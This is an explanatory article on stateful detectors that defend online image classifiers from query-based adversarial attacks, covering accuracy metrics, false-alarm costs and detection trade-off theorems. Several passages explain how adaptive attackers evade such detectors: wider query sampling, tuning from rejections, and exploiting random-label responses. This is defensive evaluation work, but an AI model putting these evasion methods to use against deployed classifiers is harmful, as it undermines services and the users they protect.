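# Robust accuracy, clean accuracy and stateful detection: why the trade-off must be measured with an adaptive attacker

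## Query attacks and detectors that remember past queries

A stateful detector defends a machine-learning model that people use over the internet. It stores the inputs that users submit, compares each new input with the stored ones, and intervenes when the new one looks like part of an attack. In these attacks, the attacker makes many attempts to find a small change to an input that makes the model answer wrongly. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which take a picture and return a label such as "dog". Companies offer such classifiers as online services. A customer sends an image and receives a label, sometimes with a confidence score for every possible label, and has no other access to the model.

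### Adversarial examples and the search for them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it, although a person would still recognise the original content. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019), which proposed stateful detection, gives the usual formal definition. For a natural image x, a classifier f and a measure d of the distance between two images, an altered image x′ is an adversarial example if d(x, x′) < ε and f(x′) ≠ f(x). The perturbation budget, ε, limits how much the attacker may change the image. Without it the problem would be trivial, since the attacker could submit a photograph of something else. In the paper's experiments, pixel values run from 0 to 1, distance is the largest change to any single value, and ε is 0.05.

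Someone with the model's weights can compute its gradient, which gives the direction of change in the input that most increases the model's error, and follow it. An attacker outside the service has to infer that direction using only the model's answers to many submitted inputs, which is called a query-based attack. The US standards agency NIST (2025) divides such attacks into score-based ones, which use the confidence scores, and decision-based ones, which use only the label. In most of them, the attacker submits several slightly different versions of the current image, works out from the answers which way to move, takes a small step in that direction and repeats the process from the new point.

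When the service returns only labels, an attacker learns little from each query. One attack, called NES (for natural evolution strategies), starts from an image that already has the wrong label and moves it gradually towards the image under attack. At each point it requests labels for random nearby images and uses the share that get the wrong label in place of a confidence score. The Boundary Attack takes random sideways steps along the border between two labels, alternating with small steps towards the image under attack. It keeps only steps that preserve the wrong label, and does not estimate a gradient. In Chen and colleagues' runs, NES took 325,200 queries on average to produce one adversarial example and the Boundary Attack took 14,720. According to NIST, recent attacks typically need fewer than 1,000.

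A thousand queries is normal for a busy customer, but an attack's queries are distinctive because they lie close together. Chen and colleagues give two reasons for this. Each iteration moves the image only a little, and the estimate of direction is accurate only if the sampled images lie near the current one. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) measured this on ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million photographs. The average distance between consecutive attack queries was 20 to 380 times smaller than that between random pairs of ordinary images.

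The images that an attack works with internally must be similar, but the attacker can alter each one before sending it, in ways that leave the model's answer unchanged. Li and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they call this similarity a fundamental invariant of query-based attacks. Random ImageNet pairs also make detection look easier than it is on real traffic, where legitimate images can be similar. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) point out in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* that stills from a surveillance camera closely resemble one another, and a detector may flag them.

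### Judging an input alone or in a sequence

Before 2019, detectors for adversarial examples were stateless, meaning they judged each input by itself. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that this kind of detection is difficult. If a detector labels a clean image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within distance ε, one can use it to build a classifier that withstands changes of up to ε/2. Given an altered image, the classifier returns the detector's label if the detector accepts the image. Otherwise, it searches within ε/2 of the altered image for any image the detector accepts and returns that image's label. The search always succeeds because the clean original is within that radius, and any image it finds is within ε of the original, so the detector labels it correctly.

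The search is far too slow to use, but it means that a claim of robust detection implies a claim of robust classification, a problem on which progress has been slow. Tramèr applied the test to 14 published detectors, and the reported results for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any then known.

The proof covers detectors that judge each input on its own. A stateful detector can give different results for the same image depending on earlier queries, so the proof's construction does not apply to it. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023) argues that a defence against decision-based attacks needs this ability, because a model that always returns its true prediction lets the attacker complete every step of the search.

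A detector that remembers past queries helps only against attacks that send a sequence of them. An attacker can instead train a substitute model privately, build the adversarial example on that model, and send the service only the finished image. To defend against this, both Chen and colleagues and Li and colleagues recommend adding adversarial training, which means training the model on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Adversarial training makes the model less accurate for every user. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, it raised the error on clean images from 7.8% to 14.6%. A stateful detector doesn't change the model, so it reduces accuracy only when it flags ordinary queries by mistake.

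### The path of one query

A stateful defense usually has six parts: a classifier, a feature extractor, a query store, a similarity procedure, a threshold and an action. This list combines the descriptions in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) and *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023).

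Say a customer uploads a photograph. The feature extractor reduces it to a compact description, designed so that similar images get similar descriptions. The similarity procedure compares this description with those in the query store, the detector's memory of past queries, and returns the distance to the nearest one or to the nearest few. The new description goes into the store as well. If the distance is above the threshold, the classifier runs and the customer gets a label. If it is below, there is a collision, and the service takes its defensive action. For a detector that looks only at the nearest stored query, the whole rule fits on one line:

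flag x if some stored query q satisfies distance(h(x), h(q)) ≤ τ,

where h is the feature extractor and τ the threshold. A larger τ flags more queries of every kind, from attackers and customers alike. Some designs count similarity instead of distance, and there the direction reverses, so that a lower threshold flags more.

When a detector flags a query, the service can refuse it or ban the account. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *AdvQDet*, propose returning the stored answer to the earlier query that matched, which gives an attacker no new information. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues use misdirection, which means deliberately returning a wrong label, in their case the model's second most probable one. Each of these responses harms a wrongly flagged customer in a different way.

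The detector of Chen and colleagues, one of two designs that recur throughout the literature, keeps a separate store of past queries for each account. Its feature extractor, a neural network, turns each image into 256 numbers. The designers trained it to place rotated, shifted or brightened copies of an image close together, because pixel distance jumps when an image shifts slightly. For each query, the detector computes the mean distance to the 50 nearest stored queries and flags the query if that mean is below a threshold. Using more neighbours permits a higher threshold at the same rate of false alarms, but the gain levels off at about 50, so the designers chose that number. The detector cannot flag anything until the account has sent 50 queries. After a detection, the service can clear the account's store and ban the user.

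Chen and colleagues expect attackers to open new accounts and measure their defence by how many an attack uses up. Li and colleagues treat accounts as practically free, so their detector, Blacklight, compares each query with those of all users, which requires a much faster comparison. Blacklight first rounds pixel values to coarse steps (quantisation), which erases very small changes. It then arranges the values in a row, slides a window along them and computes a hash, a short scrambled code, at each position. With a window of 20 values, an image of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours yields 3,053 hashes. Blacklight keeps the 50 that come first in numerical order as the image's fingerprint and flags a query whose fingerprint shares more than 25 hashes with any stored one. Every hash includes a secret random value, so an attacker cannot compute the fingerprint in advance.

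| Part | Chen detector (2019) | Blacklight (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature extractor | Neural encoder, 256 numbers per image | 50 hashes of quantised pixels |
| Query store | One per account | One for all users, emptied about once a day |
| Similarity procedure | Mean distance to the 50 nearest stored queries | Hashes shared with the best-matching stored query |
| Threshold | Distance that flags 0.1% of the training images | More than 25 shared hashes |
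| Action | Ban the account | Reject the query |

### What the rates measure

Research on robust classifiers already reports clean accuracy, the share of a standard test set that a model labels correctly, alongside accuracy under a standardised attack. *VanillaBench* (2026) draws on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that lists both for each model. When a detector is placed in front of the model, clean accuracy must be measured as the share of benign queries that receive a correct answer from the model and detector combined. Tramèr follows the same convention and counts the rejection of a clean input as an error.

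The false-positive rate is the share of benign queries that the detector flags, and the detection rate is the share of attack queries that it flags. The detection rate differs from the share of attacks that the detector flags at least once, which Li and colleagues report separately. The difference matters because a single flag interrupts an attack only if the service bans accounts, and then only until the attacker opens another one. If the service just rejects flagged queries, an attack that has one query in fifty refused may continue almost undisturbed.

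The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs for which the attacker finds an adversarial example within the limits on the number of queries and the size of the change. These limits vary widely, so success rates from different papers are seldom directly comparable. For example, Li and colleagues stopped an attack after 100,000 queries, while Chen and colleagues allowed up to 5 million in one experiment. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly both without an attack and under attack. It equals clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate), where the success rate is measured on correctly classified inputs.

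Suppose a model labels 920 of 1,000 benign images correctly. Its detector flags 50 of the 1,000, including 46 that the model would have labelled correctly, so the false-positive rate is 5% and clean accuracy falls from 92% to 87.4%. An attacker then targets the 920 correctly labelled images and succeeds on 230, so the attack success rate is 25% and robust accuracy is 0.92 × 0.75, or 69%. If the attacks send a million queries and the detector flags 900,000 of them, the detection rate is 90%. If the attacker would have succeeded on every image without the detector, then the detector raises robust accuracy from zero to 69% and lowers clean accuracy by 4.6 points.

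### Who the attacker is

That bargain depends on how the attacker behaves. A fixed attack runs with its published settings, as if no detector existed. An adapted attack has been changed to take account of how the detector works. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) requires any proposed defence to be tested with an adapted attack, made after the defence is completely specified and using everything known about it. For NES, an obvious change is to sample further from the current image. When Chen and colleagues widened the sampling radius from 0.001 to 0.064, the mean distance from an image to its 50 nearest samples rose from 0.032 to 2.32. But wider sampling also makes the attacker's estimate of direction less accurate.

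A self-adjusting attack tunes its own settings from the responses it receives. Feng and colleagues adjust their attack using the detector's refusals, while Tsingenopoulos and colleagues use reinforcement learning, a method of learning by trial and reward, and do not need refusals. Both attacks still need a human designer. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose creators had already tried adaptive attacks of their own, and concluded that such attacks cannot be automated. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues agree that inventing a new means of evasion cannot be automated, but they automate the search for the best settings once a designer has supplied the means. An adaptive attacker, in the full sense, uses adapted attacks, self-adjusting attacks or both.

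If the attacker in the invented service example adapts and the attack now succeeds on 690 of the 920 images, robust accuracy drops from 69% to 23%. Clean accuracy is still 87.4%, because customers' queries and the threshold haven't changed. The service has therefore given up 4.6 points of clean accuracy for a third of the robust accuracy it seemed to gain. For any stateful detector, we need to know how much clean accuracy it gives up for a given amount of robust accuracy, and against which attacker. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues hold that only a test with a properly adaptive attacker can measure this trade-off reliably.

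## What false alarms cost ordinary users

The detector in that example lowered the service's clean accuracy by 4.6 points because it flagged 46 images that the model would have labelled correctly. Those 46 were 92% of the 50 flagged images, the same as the model's accuracy on all images, so the example assumed that the detector was equally likely to flag images the model gets right and images it gets wrong. If that assumption holds, readers can calculate clean accuracy from the model's accuracy, the false-positive rate and what the service does after an alarm.

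### Clean accuracy under each response

Call the model's accuracy A and the false-positive rate f. A benign query escapes the detector with probability 1 − f, and the model then answers it correctly with probability A. If the service rejects every flagged query, none of those queries gets a correct answer, and

clean accuracy = (1 − f)A.

Under misdirection, the label that the service substitutes may happen to be right, because the model itself may have been mistaken. If s is the chance of that,

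clean accuracy = (1 − f)A + fs.

A service can also return the answer it gave to the most similar past query. If c is the chance that this stored answer is right for the new query,

clean accuracy = (1 − f)A + fc.

Feng and colleagues provide numbers to put into these formulas. Their classifier correctly labels 91.73% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. They also ran Blacklight on about a million images from the larger database behind CIFAR-10, and it flagged 0.2% of them at its default threshold and 0.9% at a higher one. If the service rejects flagged queries, clean accuracy is 0.998 × 91.73%, or 91.55%, at the default threshold and 90.90% at the higher one. Raising the threshold therefore produces more than four times as many false alarms but lowers clean accuracy by only about 0.6 points.

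That loss is small compared with the one from adversarial training, which lowered clean accuracy by 6.8 points in the experiment of Chen and colleagues. A detector that rejects queries would have to flag about 7.4% of benign traffic to lower it as much. The assumption about where alarms fall makes little difference when f is small, because the loss under rejection is the share of queries that the detector flags and the model would have got right, which can't exceed f. At f = 0.2%, clean accuracy is between 91.53% and 91.73% wherever the alarms fall.

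Misdirection recovers very little of the lost accuracy. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues return the model's second most probable label, which can be right only when the most probable one is wrong, so the share of substituted labels that are right, s, is at most 1 − A, or 8.27%. A label picked at random from the ten classes is right 10% of the time. At a false alarm rate of f = 0.9%, either method adds less than 0.1 percentage points of accuracy.

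With only two possible answers, s can be much larger. In *MalProtect*, Rashid and Such (2023) describe a stateful detector for services that check software files for malware. It answers "malware" to every flagged query. For an honest customer, that answer is right only when the submitted file is malicious, so s is the share of malicious files among the honest queries that the detector flags. This share could be anything from near zero to near one, depending on who uses the service.

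Clean accuracy counts a refusal and a wrong label as the same error, but they affect customers differently. If the service refuses a photograph, the customer knows there is no answer and can look for one elsewhere, whereas a customer who gets a false label has no reason to doubt it. Misdirection scores slightly higher than rejection on clean accuracy, although most customers would probably prefer the refusal.

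Li and colleagues chose to have Blacklight reject flagged queries partly because they believed false alarms would then have minimal impact on benign users. That is fair when a user loses a single answer, but the user can't fix the problem by submitting the image again. The same image always produces the same fingerprint, so a photograph that Blacklight has rejected once will match its own stored fingerprint until the store is next emptied.

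The value of c depends on what caused the false alarm. If the nearest stored image shows the same thing as the new one, the stored answer is right about as often as the model's other answers, so c is close to A and the false alarm has almost no effect on accuracy. If two unrelated images collided, c is about 10% with ten equally common classes and 0.1% with a thousand.

No measurement of c for ordinary image traffic seems to exist, but one exists for a related system. Some language-model services keep a semantic cache, which saves computation by returning an old response when a new prompt resembles an earlier one. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) replayed prompts from LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots, through such a cache. The cache matched two prompts if their similarity was at least 0.90 out of a maximum of 1. By the benchmark's own grouping of equivalent prompts, 84.2%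 of the matches were invalid.

The figure does not carry over to images, because a cache is built to find many matches and a detector is set to find few. Still, given this figure, we can't assume that c is high just because two inputs are close by some automatic measure.

### Losing an account

A banned customer loses the flagged query and every later one. If the first alarm triggers a ban, and each benign query has the same independent chance f of raising an alarm, an account stays open through n queries with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. Chen and colleagues, whose detector bans accounts, set its threshold for a false-positive rate of 0.1%. At that rate, the probability of staying open through 1,000 queries is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so a customer who sends only benign queries has a 63% chance of losing the account within 1,000 queries.

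The detector cannot flag an account's first 50 queries, which lowers the figure to 61%. Someone who sends 50 photographs or fewer is therefore never at risk, while someone who sends 100 has a 5% chance of a ban. The heaviest users are the most likely to be wrongly banned, and they also pay the most on a service that charges by the query.

Clean accuracy under bans depends on how many queries one counts. The service answers a customer's i-th query only if none of the first i raised an alarm, which has probability (1 − f)ⁱ. Averaging this over N queries gives

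clean accuracy = A × (1 − f) × (1 − (1 − f)ᴺ) / (Nf).

At f = 0.1%, this is 57.9% over 1,000 queries and 9.2% over 10,000. With rejection, it would be 91.64% in both cases. A test that scores each image separately, as classifier tests normally do, cannot detect the difference because it does not track what a customer loses across queries.

The table uses A = 91.73% and the two false-positive rates that Feng and colleagues measured for Blacklight, which rejects the queries it flags. The rows for other responses show the calculated effect of the same false alarms.

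| Response to a flagged query | Clean accuracy at f = 0.2% | Clean accuracy at f = 0.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Reject it | 91.55% | 90.90% |
| Return the second most probable label (best case) | 91.56% | 90.98% |
| Return a random label, or the stored answer to an unrelated image | 91.57% | 90.99% |
| Return the stored answer to an image of the same thing | 91.73% | 91.73% |
| Ban the account at the first alarm, over 1,000 queries | 39.6% | 10.1% |

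Chen and colleagues say in a footnote that the false-alarm rate may need to be below 0.1% in practice, though some earlier work on detecting adversarial examples accepted about 5%. To keep the chance of a wrongful ban under 1% over 1,000 queries, the rate must be no more than 0.001%, a hundredth of their setting.

The service could also wait for more than one alarm before acting on an account. At f = 0.1%, a customer has a 63% chance of raising at least one alarm in 1,000 queries, but only an 8% chance of raising at least three. But waiting for three alarms would also let an attacker raise three per account, so the attacker would need only about a third as many accounts.

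### How many alarms point to an attack

Someone at the service who looks at an alarm wants to know the chance that it comes from an attack, and the false-positive rate alone does not give that. If π is the share of attack queries in all traffic and d is the detection rate,

share of alarms that are real = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

Suppose that one query in 10,000 belongs to an attack, and that the detector flags every attack query and 0.2% of benign ones. In a million queries, it would flag 100 attack queries and about 2,000 benign ones, so about 95% of the alarms would be false. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.01%.

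Published figures look much better because experimenters use a higher proportion of attack queries. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024), which presents a detector of the same name (QPA), assumes that attacks make up 1% of queries, to imitate real conditions. Against the NES attack on ImageNet, Blacklight had a detection rate of 98% and a false-positive rate of 0.14%, and 88% of its alarms were real. If only one query in 10,000 were an attack and both rates stayed the same, 6.5% of its alarms would be real.

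The harm from false alarms depends on how the system responds to them. Suppose the million queries come from a thousand customers, who send about a thousand each, and one attacker, who sends the 100 attack queries from a single account. With a false-alarm rate f of 0.2%, rejecting flagged queries denies customers about 2,000 answers in total, an average of two each. Banning an account at its first alarm closes the attacker's account and those of about 865 customers.

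Someone reviewing the alarms could do better than the formula suggests by looking for clusters. An attack raises hundreds of alarms on similar images, whereas independent false alarms occur one at a time, on unrelated images and different accounts. But false alarms are independent only if customers send unrelated images, so a customer who sends many similar images can also set off a cluster.

### Photographs that resemble one another

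Published tests mostly simulate ordinary users whose images differ from one another. Chen and colleagues set their threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training set if someone streamed all of it through in random order. Li and colleagues measured Blacklight's false alarms on standard test sets. Low false-alarm rates on such data depend on natural images being "spread out" enough for a threshold to tell them apart, an assumption that Hooda and colleagues state explicitly.

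Even unrelated images may match more often in a busy service than in a test, since each stored image adds another chance. Li and colleagues found that Blacklight flagged fewer than 0.1% of test images at its default threshold, and the CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images. Feng and colleagues found a rate of 0.2% on a million images with the same detector and threshold. The larger number of stored images may explain part of the gap. Li and colleagues estimate that a real service can receive millions or tens of millions of queries a day.

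People also send similar or identical images. A shop photographs one pair of shoes from six angles, an app uploads the same file again after a dropped connection, and a car park camera sends a still every few seconds.

Exact repeats are the simplest case. Identical images share all 50 hashes, and Blacklight raises an alarm at 26 matches. Its false-positive rate, f, is therefore at least the share of benign queries that repeat a stored image. If 3% of benign queries are repeats, f is at least 3%, fifteen times the rate Feng and colleagues measured.

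The store covers all users, so the earlier copy may have come from someone else, as would often happen with a product picture or a widely shared joke. Chen and colleagues' detector is less likely to raise a false alarm here because it uses only the customer's own history and averages over 50 neighbours. One repeat hardly moves that average, although a long burst of similar pictures would.

A service could avoid false alarms on exact repeats by answering them from a cache. The customer would get the same answer the model would have given, and an attacker would learn nothing new. Near-repeats are harder to handle because customers and attackers both send images that differ slightly from the previous one.

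*Query Provenance Analysis* measured false alarms on near-repeats using YouTube Faces, a research collection of 3,425 videos of 1,595 people. The test treated every frame of 100 randomly chosen videos as a benign query and was repeated ten times. Blacklight flagged 31.68% of the frames. PIHA, a similar detector whose fingerprint is meant to withstand small changes to an image, flagged 23.66%. Both detectors look for the closest past query, which is nearly identical when the camera and subject stay still. QPA, which examines how queries in whole groups relate to one another, flagged 0.23%.

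With A still at 91.73%, rejecting flagged frames at a false-positive rate of 31.68% would reduce clean accuracy to 62.7%. This 29-point loss is several times the loss from adversarial training in Chen and colleagues' experiment. The assumption about where alarms fall also matters more at this rate. Clean accuracy would be 60% if the model would have classified every flagged frame correctly, and 68% if the flagged frames included all of its mistakes.

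Lee and colleagues tested Blacklight on stills from camera feeds and counted flagged sequences instead of single queries. They used 100 sequences of 50 stills each and 100 sequences of randomly chosen images. With its recommended settings for CIFAR-10, Blacklight flagged all 100 camera sequences and none of the random ones. With its settings for ImageNet, it flagged 96 camera sequences and 18 random ones. Each flagged sequence counts once, no matter how many of its queries Blacklight flagged, so these results can't be converted into a false-positive rate per query. They are consistent with the video test's findings about what triggers the detector.

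Lee and colleagues then tuned Blacklight's settings to maximize its accuracy on the whole collection. The tuned detector raised no false alarms, including on camera stills. But it found only 53 of 100 attack sequences with the CIFAR-10 settings, down from all 100, and 41 of 100 with the ImageNet settings. Only one of the five attacks behind these sequences was designed to evade Blacklight.

Both tests use videos that researchers collected for other purposes. Nobody seems to have published a false-positive rate for a stateful image detector on logged traffic from a working service, so the share of near-repeats in that traffic is unknown. The false-positive rate for customers could be close to 0.2% or many times higher.

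An average can hide which users false alarms affect most. In a hypothetical service, 5% of benign queries are video frames, which the detector flags at a rate of 31.68%, and the rest are unrelated photographs, which it flags at 0.2%. The overall false-positive rate is 1.8% and clean accuracy under rejection is 90.1%, which looks tolerable, but clean accuracy for customers who send video is 62.7%. If the service banned accounts instead of rejecting queries, customers who send video would lose their accounts almost at once, and someone looking for clusters of alarms would find these customers first.

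Returning a stored answer also helps most with video. In the face collection, all frames of a video show the same person, so the answer to the previous frame is nearly always as good as a new one. With c close to A, even a false-positive rate of 31.68% would barely reduce accuracy. Stored answers are less reliable for the car-park camera. Its stills are alike until somebody walks into the picture, and if the detector still finds a match then, the service repeats the answer for an empty car park. The average c may be excellent even if the few answers the customer needs most are wrong.

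### What the response tells an attacker

An attacker sees the same response as a customer and can use it to learn where the detector's threshold lies, so a response that is gentle on customers may lower robust accuracy.

The attacker learns from a rejection that the query was too close to a stored one, and from a normal answer that it wasn't. Each query thus yields at most one bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose outcomes are equally likely. Because the service keeps responding, the attacker can collect thousands of bits. The self-adjusting attack of Feng and colleagues uses them to find how far apart its queries must be.

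Banning accounts reveals less per query than rejecting queries can. Chen and colleagues keep their feature extractor secret and calculated how much an attacker could learn about it by getting accounts banned. The first 50 queries on an account reveal nothing, since no alarm is possible. After that, the attacker learns from which query triggers the ban, and learns most if each query has about a 1 in 18 chance of triggering it. An account then lasts about 68 queries and yields about 5.6 bits, or 0.08 bits per query, which is a twelfth of the most that rejection can reveal. Chen and colleagues expect that learning the extractor this way would take thousands of accounts, each of which costs the attacker something to open.

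They also suggest delaying the ban so that the attacker cannot tell which query caused it. The service could wait until the number of queries on the account reaches the next power of two. If no user sends more than about a million queries, there are only 21 possible moments for a ban, so each ban reveals at most 4.4 bits of information. But an attack might then need only half as many accounts, because each lasts up to twice as long.

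A finer schedule, in which each possible ban time is 10% later than the last, gives the attacker at most 10% more queries per account. But it could reveal up to 6.7 bits, more than the 5.6 estimated for immediate bans, so only the coarse schedule is certain to reveal less. Delaying a ban only postpones the loss for a customer flagged by mistake. Under the coarse schedule, a customer flagged at query 600 keeps the account until query 1,024.

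Misdirection is meant to reveal nothing, because a flagged query gets a label like any other. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues point out that Feng and colleagues' attack relies on a rejection signal, which a detector doesn't have to provide. But Feng and colleagues had already noted that an attacker could estimate which responses are random from their pattern.

They also describe a worse problem with random labels. Suppose an attacker sends the same image twice. The detector flags the second copy, and the service returns a random label, which is probably wrong. The attacker now has a misclassified image at distance zero from the original, which meets the definition of an adversarial example without any search. Returning the model's second most probable label would have the same effect whenever its first choice was right and the detector flags exact repeats.

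Whether this counts as a successful attack depends on how the label is used. An attacker who wants an image that also fools the same model elsewhere has gained nothing, because the model itself still classifies the image correctly. But suppose a website uses the service to screen uploads for banned pictures. Someone uploads a banned picture, the site blocks it, and he uploads it again. If the random label happens to be harmless, the picture goes online. An experiment that measures success by the bare model's label would not count this as a successful attack, so the robust accuracy it reports would be too high.

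Rashid and Such avoid the problem by returning "malware" after every alarm, so an alarm can never cause a malicious file to pass as harmless. The attacker sees repeated failures and may not learn that a detector exists. All of the harm falls on honest customers, whose harmless files are labelled malware after a false alarm. The method also requires an answer that is safe in every case, which a classifier that sorts photographs into a thousand classes doesn't have. Rashid and Such list other possible responses, including inconsistent labels, bans and rejection, and leave to future work which is most effective in which setting.

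Stored answers do not add random errors. An exact repeat gets the same label as before, which is right whenever the first answer was. Stored answers can still reveal the detector if the service returns confidence scores, because the model itself would hardly ever give two different images exactly the same scores. If the service returns only labels, the match is much harder to notice, since neighbouring images usually share a label anyway.

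## Why a similarity threshold trades detection against false alarms

A service can make an alarm less disruptive for a customer, but the number of alarms depends on the threshold. Customers sometimes send images that are close together, and an attacker can move attack queries further apart. Where the two ranges of distance overlap, a larger threshold catches more attack queries but also flags more customers. This trade-off would disappear if attack queries were always closer together than customers' images, because a threshold between the two ranges would catch every attack and raise no false alarms.

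In a 2023 ICML workshop paper, Hooda and colleagues tried to work out how strict this trade-off is. They prove two upper bounds on the detection rate, then measure it for two published detectors. Two of their printed formulas contain mistakes, and the bounds restrict a detector less than they seem to, but their reasoning is still the clearest account of where the trade-off comes from.

### A detector that rounds pixel values

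Hooda and colleagues begin with a toy model in which an image is a list of d numbers. The feature extractor rounds each number to the nearest whole number, which sorts the numbers into bins one unit wide. The detector flags a query only if all d rounded values equal those of a stored query.

Each natural image consists of a point p with whole-number coordinates, plus a little Gaussian (bell-curve) noise in every value, so it lies near the centre of its own set of bins. This is close to the best case for a defender, because natural images are well separated. A natural image causes a false alarm when its noise carries it out of its own bins, on the assumption that another image may already occupy the neighbouring ones. The false-positive rate f is therefore the chance that an image leaves its bins, and 1 − f is the chance that it rounds to p.

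The attacker starts from a natural image x and, to find out which way to move, adds Gaussian noise δ with standard deviation b to every value and submits x + δ. This query escapes detection if it rounds differently from x. The model does not account for a query that rounds to the same result as another stored image. The bound follows in five steps.

1. The detection rate is 1 − P(x + δ and x round differently).
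2. Count only those escapes in which x itself rounds to p. This leaves some escapes out, so the detection rate is at most 1 − P(x + δ does not round to p, and x does).
3. Split that probability in two. The detection rate is at most 1 − P(x + δ does not round to p, given that x does) × (1 − f).
4. Noise is least likely to push an image out of its bins if the image starts at their exact centre. Replacing x by p in the remaining probability therefore gives an upper bound that no longer depends on where x lies: 1 − P(p + δ does not round to p) × (1 − f).
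5. From the centre, a value leaves its bin if its noise exceeds half a unit in either direction. Write Φ(z) for the share of a standard bell curve below z. One value stays with probability 2Φ(0.5/b) − 1, and all d stay with that probability raised to the power d.

A query escapes if any value leaves its bin, so the result is

detection rate ≤ 1 − (1 − f) × [1 − (2Φ(0.5/b) − 1)ᵈ].

In the paper, the square brackets instead contain (2 − 2Φ(0.5/b))ᵈ, the chance that all d values leave their bins at once. The two expressions agree only for d = 1. The printed bound is still true, because all values leaving is rarer than at least one leaving, but it barely limits the detection rate when d is large. For 3,072 values and b = 0.15, the upper limit it gives is less than one part in 10⁹⁰⁰⁰ below 100%.

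The table applies the corrected formula to an image of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, which has 3,072 values. It uses a false-positive rate f of 0.2% and gives the noise in bin widths. The last column is the detection rate in the model itself, without the simplification in step 4. This false-positive rate implies that natural images scatter around their bin centres with a spread of about 0.10 bin widths, and an attack query carries that scatter as well as the attacker's noise.

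| Attacker's noise b, in bin widths | Corrected upper bound | Detection rate in the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100% | 97% |
| 0.10 | 99.8% | 27% |
| 0.12 | 91% | 1.3% |
| 0.15 | 7% | below 0.01% |
| 0.20 | 0.2% | below 0.01% |

The bound falls sharply between b = 0.10 and b = 0.15 because one value leaving its bin is enough to escape detection. At b = 0.10, a value that starts at the centre of its bin has about a six in ten million chance of leaving, so usually none of the 3,072 values does. At b = 0.15, the chance is about nine in ten thousand, so two or three values leave on average.

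The formula depends very little on f directly. Halving f to 0.1% lowers the bound by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The bin width, which acts as the threshold in this model, matters much more because b is measured relative to it. If a defender makes the bins 50% wider, noise of 0.15 bin widths becomes noise of 0.10, and the bound rises from 7% to 99.8%. But wider bins hold more natural images, so two customers' images are more likely to share a set of bins.

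### Detectors that match part of an image

No published detector is as brittle as this one, so the percentages in the table are only an illustration. Blacklight also rounds pixel values, but it requires a match on just over half of a fingerprint. The 2020 paper by Li and colleagues includes a formula for what partial matching does. Suppose an image yields N hashes in all, two images differ in D of them, and the fingerprint holds S. The chance that Blacklight flags the pair is at most the chance of drawing more than T unchanged hashes when S are drawn at random from the N:

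P(flag) ≤ Σ C(N − D, k) × C(D, S − k) / C(N, S), summed over k from T + 1 to S,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. In their tests on small images, the bound lay close to the measured rate.

With the default settings for such images (N = 3,053, S = 50 and T = 25), the bound is about 90% if an attacker changes 40% of the hashes, 44% at 50%, 6% at 60%, and below 0.1% at 70%. The decline is smoother than in the toy model but still steep.

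Partial matching also raises the amount of noise an attacker needs. The toy detector loses its match once a single value crosses into another bin. With partial matching, each hash covers a window of 20 neighbouring values and changes if any of them crosses. If crossings fall at random, about half of the hashes change once one value in thirty has crossed, or roughly 100 of the 3,072.

### Feature extractors in general

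The second theorem of Hooda and colleagues drops the rounding. It covers any feature extractor h that keeps distances in rough proportion, which means that two positive constants exist, K_L and K_U, such that

K_L × ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ≤ K_U × ‖x₁ − x₂‖

for every pair of images. The double bars denote ordinary straight-line distance, and mathematicians call the constants Lipschitz constants. The detector flags a query whose features lie within τ of a stored query's features.

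An attack query x + δ can be flagged only if K_L × ‖δ‖ is at most τ. The detection rate is therefore no higher than P(‖δ‖ ≤ τ/K_L), and what remains is to limit τ. Two natural images certainly collide if K_U times their distance is at most τ, so a large τ forces a high false-positive rate. To say how high, the proof uses Markov's inequality: a quantity that is never negative and has average M is at least t with probability no more than M/t. If M is the average distance between two natural images, then f ≥ 1 − K_U × M/τ, which rearranges to τ ≤ K_U × M/(1 − f). Hence

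detection rate ≤ P(‖δ‖ ≤ R), where R = (K_U/K_L) × M/(1 − f).

The length of the noise in d dimensions is close to b√d, and for 3,072 values it varies by only about 1.3% between draws. The bound is therefore almost 100% while b√d is a few per cent below R, and almost zero once it is a few per cent above. Since K_U is at least as large as K_L, the theorem restricts detection only if the attacker's noise is at least about as long as the average distance between two unrelated photographs. The distances between attack queries that Li and colleagues measured on ImageNet were 20 to 380 times smaller than that average. For noise that short, the theorem allows a detector to catch everything.

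Markov's inequality is the weak step because it uses only the average distance, while false alarms come from the closest pairs. Lowering f from 1% to 0.1% changes R by less than 1%, but it can require a much smaller threshold in a real detector. When Chen and colleagues replaced the neural encoder in their detector with plain pixel distance and held false alarms at 0.1%, the threshold on the average distance to 50 neighbours was 5.07. Gaussian noise of that length has a standard deviation of about 0.09 per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Even the widened NES samples, at an average distance of 2.32, were well inside the threshold.

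The theorem's assumption also fails for the detectors it is meant to describe. If two different images round to the same hashes, their features are at distance zero, so K_L must be zero and the bound becomes 100% regardless of the noise. Chen and colleagues' encoder also violates the assumption, because it compresses 3,072 numbers into 256, and no continuous function can do that without mapping some different inputs to the same output.

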